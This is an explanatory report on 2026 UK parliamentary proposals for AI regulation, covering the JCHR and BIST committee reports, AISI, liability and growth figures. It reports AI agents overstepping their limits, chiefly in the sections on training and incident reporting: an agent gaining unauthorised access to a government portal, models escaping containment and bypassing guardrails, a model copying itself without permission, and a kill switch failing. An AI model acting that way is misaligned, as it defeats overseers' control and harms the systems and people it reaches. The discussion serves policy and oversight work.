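Sceptics can point to statements by Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee. His September letter to the companies already described Britain's policy framework as "not yet fit for the future". According to Infobae, he told Wired that the session was intended to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could rely on voluntary self-regulation. A chair who has a conclusion in mind before a hearing is likely to choose witnesses and questions that support it.

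There are few clear examples from autumn 2026 of hearings bringing out facts that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks before Duff Gordon told MPs about it. The Financial Times had reported AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 before de Zoete wrote to Byrne about it. His letter did put an official account on the record, including that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On Mythos, however, he mostly repeated what Anthropic had already made clear, that no organisation outside the United States had access.

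Other letters produced even less. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked, among other things, what companies have to report after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and how Matt Clifford could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research. She set a deadline of 18 September and said she would publish the reply, but the Commons was due to transfer AI policy to Byrne's committee before then, on 14 September.

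Byrne wrote to the same minister on 16 September and received a reply within a week. Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation, enclosed a newspaper article he had written, and said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The denial is not very important, but it became public because a committee asked.

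At a different hearing, on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to the Liaison Committee from a letter that AISI had sent him that weekend. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also said that attackers had used AI tools in a major cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* does not suggest that a question forced him to disclose the letter. He seems to have brought it to read out, and he might have disclosed it elsewhere if there had been no hearing.

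Hearings seem to be better at getting named people to commit themselves. Before 13 October, people could guess that OpenAI would withdraw a model if British intelligence had good evidence against it. Now a vice-president of the company has described what it would do and admitted that it might not be able to stop a model that others host. If OpenAI behaves differently in a real case, MPs can cite his answer against the company, provided somebody remembers it.

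### An inquiry that stays open

Obtaining evidence from AI developers and officials is difficult in an ordinary inquiry, because the inquiry ends with a report and the committee moves on. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry will continue after each report. The committee says it will choose between hearings, correspondence, visits and short reports according to the issue, and will time its work to reach governments, regulators and companies before they make decisions. It also promises to return to questions that witnesses did not answer, and to test what companies and officials say against independent evidence and the experience of people affected.

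An open inquiry suits AI better than the usual kind because a company's safety policy can change between a committee's first hearing and its report, and former employees' knowledge goes out of date just as quickly. It would let the committee ask Google DeepMind again whether it accepts binding rules, invite a researcher who left Meta last month, or ask OpenAI what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

An inquiry without an end date does not give the committee any new powers, so companies can still decline repeat invitations. It also puts less pressure on members to reach a conclusion, although that did not slow this committee's first report. It depends on members continuing to care about AI when other subjects compete for their time. A general election would end it, because the Commons sets up its committees again in each Parliament.

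## What regulator did the UK's human rights committee propose in 2026?

In its report of 14 September 2026, the JCHR proposed a single independent regulator with powers over AI in every sector. The regulator could test a system before release, block its sale, and order a remedy for anyone the system had harmed. The committee meant the regulator to cover ordinary hiring software as well as AI that might escape human control.

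The report contains 59 numbered findings, 20 of which are recommendations to the government, according to Rijo. The central recommendation is an AI Bill. Ministers had said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The JCHR proposed a much broader Bill that would also cover less powerful systems and the organisations that use them. It would also give effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified.

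### Why existing law applies too late

The committee first argues that British laws that could apply to AI mostly do so at deployment, when an organisation puts a system to use. The legal duties therefore fall mainly on the employer or bank that bought the system, and few fall on the company that designed it and chose its training data. The committee thinks this is the wrong way round, because the designer is often best placed to find and correct a fault.

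The same gap appears in several laws, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The Equality Act 2010 covers organisations that provide services to the public, but not businesses that supply other businesses, so it may not apply to developers. The Human Rights Act 1998 binds only public authorities, and private companies do nearly all AI development. Makers of defective products are liable for some kinds of harm even if they were not careless, but this covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A developer can also use a contract to exclude liability for harm it has caused.

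These gaps would matter less if a regulator could check a system before anyone used it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) words this more cautiously, as a lack of power to test "some AI systems". That is probably more accurate, since software that counts as a medical device already has to meet safety rules before sale. But no regulator has this power across the economy, although Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 have some responsibility for AI. Existing regulators' remits may also be too narrow. Ofcom, for example, has indicated that its remit covers discriminatory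 content online only if the content is criminal.

The last problem in the diagnosis is that people may struggle to get a remedy. They cannot challenge a decision if they do not know that AI played a part in it. Ludlam and colleagues cite the committee's example of an employer that used AI to monitor a workplace and took disciplinary action without substantiating the allegations. An employee who does find out may not get enough information to contest the decision, may not be able to afford a claim, and may not know which regulator to approach. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that witnesses also told the committee that AI's harms are highly scalable. The same unfair software may be in use at hundreds of companies, so it can affect far more people than an unfair manager in one office.

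Not everyone who gave evidence thought the law was inadequate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. The ICO is expert in data protection law, but its answer was about that field and does not address the gap in the Equality Act or the lack of testing before release.

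### What the Bill would contain

The committee wants Parliament to put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes of practice, which a regulator can revise faster than Parliament can amend a statute. It did not draft clauses. The Act would classify AI systems by the risk they pose to human rights, and low-risk systems would face fewer requirements. The committee's examples of low-risk uses are planning a party, shopping and simple administration.

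Companies would have a duty of due diligence, requiring them to take the steps necessary to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights. These steps would depend on the company's role and the gravity of the risk. The developer of a general-purpose model might have to test whether it produces discriminatory answers, a firm that adapts the model for recruitment might have to test the adapted version, and an employer might have to check how its managers use the results. The committee thought the EU's AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for working out these duties.

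An organisation using a system with significant effects on people would have to disclose this and give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of what it was using the system for. Developers would also have to pass information down the supply chain. The first duty depends on the second, because a bank cannot explain a score if its supplier will not say how the software produces it.

The committee also wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions. Data protection law already gives people some protection when a machine makes a decision about them, but an organisation can put an employee at the end of the process and call the decision a human one. According to Legal Cheek, the JCHR says that a "human in the loop" is not enough unless that person has the information and independence to scrutinise the result properly. The committee recommends that ministers use their existing powers under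 the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, which they could do without waiting for an AI Bill.

Companies would need approval before supplying or using systems with a high risk of harming human rights. The Bill would ban some uses altogether, including subliminal techniques, which influence people without their awareness, and software that infers emotions. It would also ban "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". The definition of "inappropriate" could affect public bodies in the UK, which already use AI to detect benefit fraud, predict crime and identify faces in public places. The committee would leave the exact list of banned practices to a public consultation.

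### The sentence on superintelligence

The committee's most far-reaching proposal is to prohibit the "development and provision of very powerful AI systems", such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that far surpasses them. The committee said these very powerful systems "risk causing widespread and very serious harm", including through a capacity "to evade effective human control".

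This wording has two possible readings. It may ban all AGI and superintelligence, on the grounds that they are always too dangerous, or it may ban only systems that carry the risk described, in which case a developer could build AGI if it showed that people could control it. The absence of a comma before "which" in the committee's text slightly favours the narrower reading. Mondaq's summary has a comma there, so it reads more like a ban on both technologies. The difference would matter a great deal to a company trying to build AGI, and a consultation or a bill would have to settle it.

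The press release leaves out the committee's proposal to stop anyone in the UK from developing a whole class of AI. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its examples of possible bans are subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling and biometric data.

Members of the committee cited OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 as a case of AI ignoring or overriding instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

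### The oversight body

The JCHR's regulator would have powers at every stage of a system's life. The main ones, as listed by the committee's press release and the two articles on Mondaq, are these:

| Stage | What the body could do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Test and evaluate AI systems; decide whether to approve high-risk ones; prohibit a launch if it finds an unacceptable risk |
| In use | Monitor harms and risks; publish mandatory codes of practice; set transparency requirements; keep a public repository of incidents |
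| After a complaint or incident | Act as the central point of contact; investigate; order a system's withdrawal from the market; sanction companies; order remedies for individuals |

The power to order remedies is unusual. The ICO, for example, can fine a company for misusing personal data but cannot award compensation to the people affected, who have to go to court. The JCHR wants the proposed body to settle individual cases without prohibitive costs for complainants. This would make it partly a regulator and partly an ombudsman, and handling complaints could take up a lot of its staff's time if everyone with a grievance about AI went to it.

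AISI would continue to exist, and the committee wants Parliament to give it a basis in law. The committee also wants developers of powerful models to be required to submit new ones to AISI for testing. Mondaq lists this separately from the recommendation for an oversight body, which would also test systems. It would make sense for AISI to examine frontier models and for the oversight body to act on AISI's findings, but this division would have to be set out in a bill. Otherwise a developer might have to satisfy both bodies, or each might assume that the other had done the testing.

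The powers in the table are also poorly suited to enforcing the proposed ban on superintelligence. They allow the body to prevent a launch or order a withdrawal, but the ban would apply earlier, to development. To enforce the ban, a regulator would need to know about large training runs and be able to stop them.

### One refusal, from developer to remedy

Suppose a bank refuses to open an account for a woman who moved to Britain two years ago. The bank scored her application with a tool that a software company built and sold to twenty banks. The tool marks people down for a short address history, and nobody at the bank has noticed that it therefore turns away an unusually high number of applicants from ethnic minorities.

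Under current law, the software company has no general duty to look for this fault before it sells the tool. The Equality Act may not apply to the company because it supplies banks rather than the public, and the Human Rights Act does not apply because it is not a public authority. The rules on defective products do not cover the tool because it is not part of a physical product. The company's contract with the bank may well exclude liability for bad scores.

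The bank faces more legal constraints. It serves the public, so the Equality Act applies to it, and it must also follow data protection law. But one of its employees looked at the score for a few seconds and clicked to confirm the refusal. If that counts as meaningful human involvement, the bank can argue that the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply.

The bank writes to the woman to say that she does not meet its criteria. She may never learn that software scored her. If she finds out and suspects discrimination, she needs figures on how the tool treated other applicants. The bank may not have them, and the software company may regard them as confidential. A court case could cost far more than the account is worth to her. Banking is one of the better sectors for complaints because she can also go to a free ombudsman, but the ombudsman would decide her case without testing the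 tool, which twenty banks use.

Under the JCHR's scheme, checks would start before the bank bought the tool. If the law classed the tool as high-risk, the software company would have to carry out due diligence, presumably including a comparison of scores between ethnic groups, and then get approval to sell it. If the fault still got through, the bank would have another chance to find it, using information the company had to provide. The bank would have to tell the woman that it used AI and what for, and the employee's click would no longer count as human involvement.

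She could then take her complaint to the oversight body, which could investigate and order a remedy. It could also sanction the software company, the bank or both, and have the tool withdrawn from all twenty banks. Withdrawing the tool would probably do more good than any remedy for her, since most of the other people refused would never have complained.

If the law put the tool in a lower class, it would not need prior approval, and the fault might again go unnoticed until somebody complained. The scheme also does not guarantee the woman an account, because the bank could reconsider her application fairly and still refuse it. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposed a "reverse burden of proof", which would have helped her more with a discrimination claim by making the other side show that it had not discriminated. This was a suggestion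 to the committee, not one of the committee's own main proposals.

### Objections and the committee's replies

Ludlam and colleagues, who work for the law firm Brabners, object that a new Act would take too long to draft and implement to deal with immediate risks. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the JCHR, thinks the risk of delay is a reason to act quickly. He said that in a fast-moving industry, a government that waits and sees will only notice the growing risks late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. Sobel's argument is stronger, because even if a law takes three years, it will be in place sooner if ministers start now.

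The Brabners lawyers' other point about timing is harder to answer. Developers keep updating AI after they release it, so no version is final. The committee's codes of practice would help the rules keep up, but they do not settle what happens when a company gets approval for a tool in March and replaces the model inside it in April. If the regulator has to approve every significant change, companies may delay updates that would make their products safer, but if it does not, the approval will soon apply to a version that is no longer in use.

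Patrick Gibbs of Epiphany Dynamics told the magazine TechRound that small firms could face "compliance costs designed for a completely different category of company", and he wants a bill to distinguish between large and small AI operators. The committee says that low-risk systems would have lighter duties and that the law should not place unjustified burdens on business, particularly small firms. But the duties it proposes depend more on a company's role and the level of risk than on its size. A three-person start-up selling high-risk recruitment software would need approval, just as a large company would. This is hard on the start-up, but the harm to a job applicant does not depend on the size of the company that wrote the software.

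The committee also denies that its proposals "need compromise" AI's contribution to economic growth. Ludlam and colleagues answer that too much regulation could push developers towards countries with fewer restrictions, though neither side has offered figures. A company that moved abroad would still have to follow British rules on what it sells in Britain, so the greater risk may be that it stops selling there or launches its products there last. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman on the digital economy in the Lords, welcomed the report and said that growth and human rights protection were, "done properly, the same project".

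Ludlam and colleagues also criticise the breadth of the new body's remit. They call a single regulator for every sector "ambitious", and worry that it would apply the same rules everywhere without understanding how hospitals or law firms use AI. They think it would have to work closely with existing regulators. The JCHR argues that a central body is needed because the present arrangements leave gaps and confuse the people they should protect. Sophie Sheldon, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, said the report supports those who think the "current patchwork" is struggling, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

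A new regulator could also run short of money and expertise, as existing ones have. Computer Weekly reported that when Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave evidence in February 2026, the committee heard that regulators needed more funding and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough. The JCHR's proposed regulator would need people who can test advanced models, and it would have to compete with AISI and the developers to hire them.

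## What regulator did the Commons business committee propose for frontier AI?

The BIST Committee proposed a regulator for high-risk AI systems, with powers that would begin while a developer is still training a model. The regulator could pause a training run, hold back a release or suspend a service already in use. The JCHR's regulator would also cover ordinary hiring software and would do most of its work from release onwards.

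The committee's report of 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. About half of the report covers ten gaps in British safeguards. It is the first in a series and deals mainly with what ministers can do domestically in the short and medium term.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) starts from the claim that frontier AI is "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". A footnote supports this with a few answers from the hearing of 13 October. The low question numbers suggest that all these answers came from the former employees, who are first on the witness list. Alone, they would be weak support, since critics of the industry could be expected to say this. The committee also relies on the incidents of the summer and autumn, which are better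 evidence.

### Ministers, testers and enforcers

The committee proposes dividing the work between three parties. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would give them technical evidence, and a separate statutory regulator would enforce the resulting requirements.

Suppose AISI finds that a new model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. AISI would report how often the model succeeded and how confident the testers were. Ministers would already have set a limit on this kind of help. The regulator would apply that limit to AISI's findings and, if the model exceeded it, order the developer to withhold the model.

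This arrangement keeps AISI out of enforcement. The committee thinks AISI's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talented people, and it wants to protect both. Companies may well be more candid with a tester that cannot fine them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had also argued that AISI should be an independent technical body, not a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as it keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments amid growing calls for regulation.

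The drawback is that organisations have to pass evidence to each other, possibly in the last days before a launch. The regulator would also need staff who understand AISI's results well enough to defend an order against the developer's experts. The committee accepts the general need for expertise, writing that nobody can manage AI safety unless the government can "assemble the right skills to do the job".

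The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) reports that the committee also says companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who acts when a developer breaches them.

### Thresholds, access and verification

The first gap the committee lists is the lack of definitions of harm and risk. Developers have their own safety thresholds, which differ, and no British law defines which harms are unacceptable or how likely they are allowed to be. The committee wants ministers to decide both.

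Ministers would set limits for some harms that have not happened yet. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave his annual account of threats to the country on the day of the October hearing. According to Infobae, the misuse of AI that worried him most was its potential to transform biological weapons, although he said this had not yet happened.

The companies could try to agree on limits among themselves instead. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that frontier developers coordinate on common safety standards under a narrow exemption from American competition law. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He warned that people could see it as "moat digging",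 or protecting their position against competitors. If ministers set the thresholds, rival companies do not have to negotiate them in private, though they will still lobby ministers about them.

AISI also has no right of access to models, so it sees only what developers choose to show it. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, which showed how little AISI could do about a refusal. The committee wants statutory powers of access, and wants developers of designated high-risk systems to be required to give independent evaluators "meaningful access".

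Meaningful access has to cover more than the product customers will use. An evaluator with only the public version may see it refuse to write malicious software. With the safeguards switched off, the evaluator can find out what the model would do for somebody who got past them. Training data can also help explain where a dangerous ability came from.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, had reached a similar conclusion in July. In its report, the institute said AISI had built world-class technical capacity but was "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access, attach conditions to a release and intervene when harm appeared.

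Access alone does not establish whether a developer's safety claims are true, and the committee treats the lack of independent verification as a separate gap. To check a company's claim that its model will not help with cyber-attacks, an outsider needs to know how the company tested the model, repeat some of the tests and try methods the company did not think of. At present, developers judge whether their systems meet their own standards. The bill would require developers of high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence, and the regulator could demand independent verification.

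The choice of verifier matters because verifiers have different incentives. Amodei has proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to developers, while Elon Musk suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. Rival laboratories know the technology, but they would see a competitor's product early and would benefit from delaying it. Commercial evaluators have an incentive to be lenient if the developer picks and pays them, because they want to be hired again. The regulator could avoid both problems by appointing the evaluator itself and charging the developer for the work.

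### Training, testing and internal use

The committee also found insufficient controls on what happens inside a company before it releases a model. This covers training, testing and "internal deployment", which means using an unreleased model for the company's own work, such as writing software.

By November there was plenty of evidence of AI models exceeding their limits. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that they had failed to contain models, some of which had reached live systems. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. That total is hard to interpret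 because it combines incidents of differing seriousness, from bypassing a guardrail to escaping a test environment.

The committee wants containment requirements that a regulator can enforce, and a power to pause high-risk training and testing. The proposal is a clear break with the 2023 white paper and follows directly from the attack on Hugging Face, which a check on the day of release would not have prevented.

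But a rule on testing could do harm if it led companies to test less. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers have to let it try, so tests for dangerous abilities are themselves risky. A developer that wanted to avoid the regulator's attention could run fewer of them. The rules would have to make these tests compulsory and focus on where a company runs them, what the model can reach from there and who monitors it.

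### Evidence before release

The fifth gap concerns what developers must show before they put a high-risk system on the market. The committee recommends mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before deployment. Developers would no longer decide for themselves whether a model was powerful enough to need independent testing.

This would shift the burden of proof from AISI to the company. AISI now has to find a problem and persuade the company to take it seriously. Under the bill, the company would have to make a case for safety, and doubts about the evidence would count against release.

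The report's summary refers to "safety-proof evidence", an unfortunate phrase because tests can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it never will. A regulator that demanded strict proof of safety would approve no models. The most a developer can offer is an argument supported by evidence, including what its testers looked for and did not find.

Under the committee's proposal, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This addresses the problem of updates, which the JCHR's proposals left unresolved. A company would have to return to the regulator if it replaced the model inside an approved product with one that could do significantly more, removed a safeguard, or sold a research tool to hospitals for use on patients. Routine repairs could go ahead without a fresh assessment. Companies that change their products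 every week will want to know exactly which changes count as material.

### Incident reports and the power to stop

The committee heard that AI incident reporting is fragmented. It wants reporting to be compulsory and to include near misses. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had earlier given companies examples of what they might have to report, including a model copying itself without permission.

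In the Australian case, the agent entered the Medicare portal in June, but the public did not learn of it until 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it. A legal deadline for reporting would have helped if OpenAI had known about the incident earlier, but if the company had not noticed it, only better monitoring would have helped.

Collecting reports of near misses would let a regulator learn from an agent that almost escaped before another one does. Judging by Axios's figure, there could be a great many near misses. A regulator that received tens of thousands of reports, all treated as equally urgent, might miss the important one, so the law would need to separate what a company must report within hours from what it can put in a monthly return. Incident reporting was also among the four "guardrails" that Burnham described on 30 November, but according to 10 Downing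 Street, he was seeking them through international agreement.

The committee says the government lacks a "power to stop", without which reports are of limited use. At present, the government can rely only on developers' promises. The proposed regulator could delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

A legal order to stop a system also works only if someone is able to stop it. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers intervened by hand. That is a long time for software that can attack other computers. It would make sense for the regulator to require developers to show that their kill switches work before a training run begins, and to test them again during the run.

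The regulator might also need the power to order cloud companies, as well as developers, to suspend services, because a cloud company that hosts a model can switch it off.

### Models that nobody can recall

The power to stop does not work for open-weight models. A developer that finds a serious fault in a model it hosts can withdraw the model the same day. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training, copies may be on thousands of computers.

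The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects these models to spread around the world, partly because of their low cost. Software that no British body has assessed could then become embedded in the economy. The committee asks for stronger safeguards where a release cannot be reversed.

Those safeguards have to come before publication. An evaluator would need to consider what an open-weight model can do after users remove its protections, because they can retrain it on their own machines. A developer might publish in stages, giving researchers access first. None of this binds a company in China that publishes its weights on a foreign website. British law could still restrict companies that host the model in Britain or build products on it, which would protect their customers but would not hinder a criminal who had downloaded a copy.

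Open-weight models have advantages too, because small companies can adapt them without paying a large developer for each use and independent researchers can examine them. A tough rule on irreversible release would therefore affect competition as well as safety, which is the concern the Lords raised about regulation in 2024.

### Liability and whistleblowers

The committee found that people harmed by AI lack adequate routes to redress and that responsibility is unclear along the supply chain. It comes closest on this issue to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which also wanted developers to bear more of the responsibility. The BIST Committee wants ministers to clarify who is responsible for what, and wants criminal offences to cover both harmful misuse and activities that enable it.

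A small accountancy practice might use an AI agent that sends clients' tax records to the wrong people. One company made the model, a second built it into accounting software, and the practice chose the settings. If liability rules were clear, the clients would know whom to sue, and each company would have a reason to prevent the faults it could control, since its insurer would ask about them.

The last item on the committee's list is protected channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns. Former staff told the committee that contracts and money discourage people from speaking up. Several of the other remedies depend on this protection, because a regulator that must rely on a company's own incident reports will find it hard to know what the company has left out, and employees are the most likely to notice.

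The bill would also make some dangerous practices illegal. Once the law requires containment and incident reports, an engineer who reports a poorly contained experiment would be reporting a breach of the law.

### The powers in order

The table puts the main duties and powers, as SCL describes them, in the order in which they would affect a model.

| Point in the model's life | What the developer would have to do | What the regulator could do |
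|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Keep the model contained | Pause high-risk training or testing |
| Before release | Support its safety claims and give evaluators access | Require independent verification; delay or prohibit deployment |
| In use | Report incidents and near misses | Suspend a service if nobody can control the risks |
| After a material change | Have the system assessed again | Restrict or suspend it if the new risks are too great |

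The regulator would often have its best opportunity to act during training, when it would know least because the model is unfinished and its abilities are uncertain. Few people outside the company depend on the model at that stage, so a pause mainly wastes the developer's time and computing power. A year after release there may be good evidence of harm, but hospitals and banks may by then rely on the service, so suspending it could itself be dangerous. A cautious regulator would use its early powers more and would sometimes stop a model that would have turned out to be harmless.

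### Why five approaches

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants more than a regulator. It says that five approaches "may be necessary" together, because each has limitations on its own. They are targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and international cooperation.

Targeted laws are precise, so companies know what to do. A rule requiring developers to isolate test environments would deal with one cause of the summer's incidents. But Parliament can only write such rules for dangers it knows about, and the committee says that AI's full potential is still unclear.

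A general duty to prevent harm applies to risks that nobody foresaw. British health and safety law similarly requires employers to take reasonable precautions without naming every machine. But such a duty is vague, so a developer may not know what counts as reasonable for a new kind of model until a regulator or court decides, possibly after an accident. Targeted rules can set out what is required in familiar cases, while the duty covers the rest.

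Digital rights help individuals who can show that AI has treated them badly, such as the woman in the bank example. They help less with a cyber-attack on a hospital network, where thousands of people suffer minor harm, some suffer serious harm, and few could identify the model responsible. These rights also apply mostly after the damage has been done.

Criminal law can deter people from using a model to design malware if the police can find and prosecute them, but it is of little use when nobody intended the harm, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

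International rules could cover developers beyond the reach of British law, but they need the agreement of other governments, above all those of the United States and China. The committee therefore says that work on a treaty must not delay safeguards in the UK.

If the approaches were combined, a developer might follow every specific rule and still face a claim that it had failed in its general duty. Parliament would have to say whether compliance with the regulator's requirements was a defence. If it was, companies would have more certainty but would do only what the rules required. The committee asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together, and that strategy should address this question.

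### Where the £400 billion comes from

The committee presents safety as a condition of growth. It argues that AI will make Britain richer only if people and businesses adopt it, that they will adopt it only if they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It says small firms in particular would use AI with more confidence if they knew somebody was controlling the risks.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that produces economic research, estimated that AI could raise UK labour productivity growth by between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year over the next decade. Based on this estimate, the committee put the gain at up to £38 billion of extra output each year, with the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

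The £38 billion and £400 billion figures are consistent. According to a footnote, the calculation uses current GDP, and £38 billion is 1.3% of about £2.9 trillion. Growth of 1.3% a year on that base, compounded for ten years, adds about £403 billion. AI adds £38 billion in the first year, and each later year adds a slightly larger amount to that gain, so the annual gain reaches £400 billion only at the end of the decade.

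Both figures use the top of the OECD's range. The bottom of the range, 0.4 points, gives about £12 billion in the first year and £120 billion after ten years. The calculation also assumes that people work as many hours in total as they would have without AI, so that all of the gain in productivity (output per hour) becomes higher output. If some workers lose their jobs and do not find others, the economy will grow by less.

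More importantly, the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, not what regulation might add. To estimate how much growth depends on the bill, someone would have to measure how many businesses are avoiding AI because they distrust it, and how many of those a regulator would reassure. A small firm may hesitate because the software makes mistakes, costs too much or handles customer data badly. It is probably less concerned about an agent escaping from a laboratory in California, although one serious attack could change that.

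The committee's second economic argument is that Britain could export AI assurance, the testing and certifying of AI systems for others. The report supports this with two answers from an April 2026 hearing, where the first witnesses were the computer scientists Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall. The Business and Trade Committee's chair opened that session by naming safety among Britain's "real strengths". Mandatory verification would give the assurance industry customers at home, much as compulsory audits do for accountants. The industry could sell abroad only if foreign governments and companies accepted its results and foreign developers let its testers see their models.

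### What a bill would still have to define

The duties in the committee's scheme apply to "designated high-risk systems", so someone has to decide which systems qualify. The committee also uses "high risk" differently from the JCHR, whose use of the term could cover a biased recruitment tool.

A bill could cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Developers know this figure roughly in advance, so a regulator could apply the test before training starts. It is a crude measure because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power. Measuring what a model can do is more accurate, but is not possible until training is under way. A law that covers both training and release would probably need both tests, with computing power as the early trigger and capability as the later one.

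Setting the level of acceptable risk is harder still. Engineers can estimate how often a valve in a power station will fail because they have records of many valves, but there is no comparable record of frontier models causing disasters. Ministers could avoid false precision by limiting capabilities that AISI can test directly, such as how much a model helps an untrained person attempting a biological attack. But setting such a limit still involves judging how many people would attempt an attack, and MI5 knows more about that than AISI does.

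It is also unclear how an order would bind a foreign developer, since the committee acknowledges that such developers are beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach". Britain can set conditions for selling AI to British customers, and a company that values the market may comply. It is much harder to make an American company pause a training run in an American data centre when it has not yet offered the model to anyone in Britain.

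Google DeepMind would be easier to regulate than its American rivals because it is based in London, and its staff and much of its management are within reach of a British court. If the power to pause training could be enforced only against DeepMind, Google would have a reason to move the work elsewhere.

An American developer could respond to an order from the regulator by withdrawing its product from Britain. That would protect British customers from the product's faults, but an agent that escaped during a test in the United States could still attack computers in Britain.

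## Should the powers go to one regulator, existing regulators or the testing institute?

The JCHR wants one regulator for all AI, and the BIST Committee wants one for high-risk systems, with the power to intervene during training. Other parliamentarians would rather give existing regulators more money and a coordinator, or give AISI a basis in law. Alex Sobel, who chairs the JCHR, has introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence. Some of these proposals are compatible, and some are more alike than their names suggest.

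### One regulator for all AI

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has been trying to create an AI Authority since November 2023, when he introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. He opened its second reading by telling the Lords that it was "time to legislate and to lead", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). The bill fell at the 2024 election. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage, and that session of Parliament has since ended.

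In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (February 2026), Holmes says the Authority would coordinate existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor risks that run across the economy. The bill would also write principles such as safety, fairness and contestability into law. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes the proposal as a single AI regulator, but Holmes describes a more limited role. His summary does not mention a power to approve products or take them off the market, both of which the JCHR's regulator would have.

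The best argument for such a body is that some areas have no regulator. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Holmes described young people who fail to reach a shortlist without knowing that software rejected them. Recruitment, unlike banking, has no regulator of its own. The same people may also encounter AI in the tax, benefits and health systems, and Holmes asked how they could expect consistent treatment without some "guiding mind". Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that lawyers' problems with AI, such as bias and confidentiality, were the same as everyone else's. He wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary, and preferably one regulator.

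Holmes also cites 2025 research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. This finding does not help much in choosing between designs, since most of them could include an independent body.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free speech online, wants a watchdog for a different reason. Its *AI and the Public Sector* (August 2026) is mainly about AI that the state uses on its own citizens. The group wants an authority independent of both government and industry and accountable to Parliament. Public bodies would have to get each system authorised for a specified use, and approval for high-risk systems would expire. The authority could also block a deployment or require an audit, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

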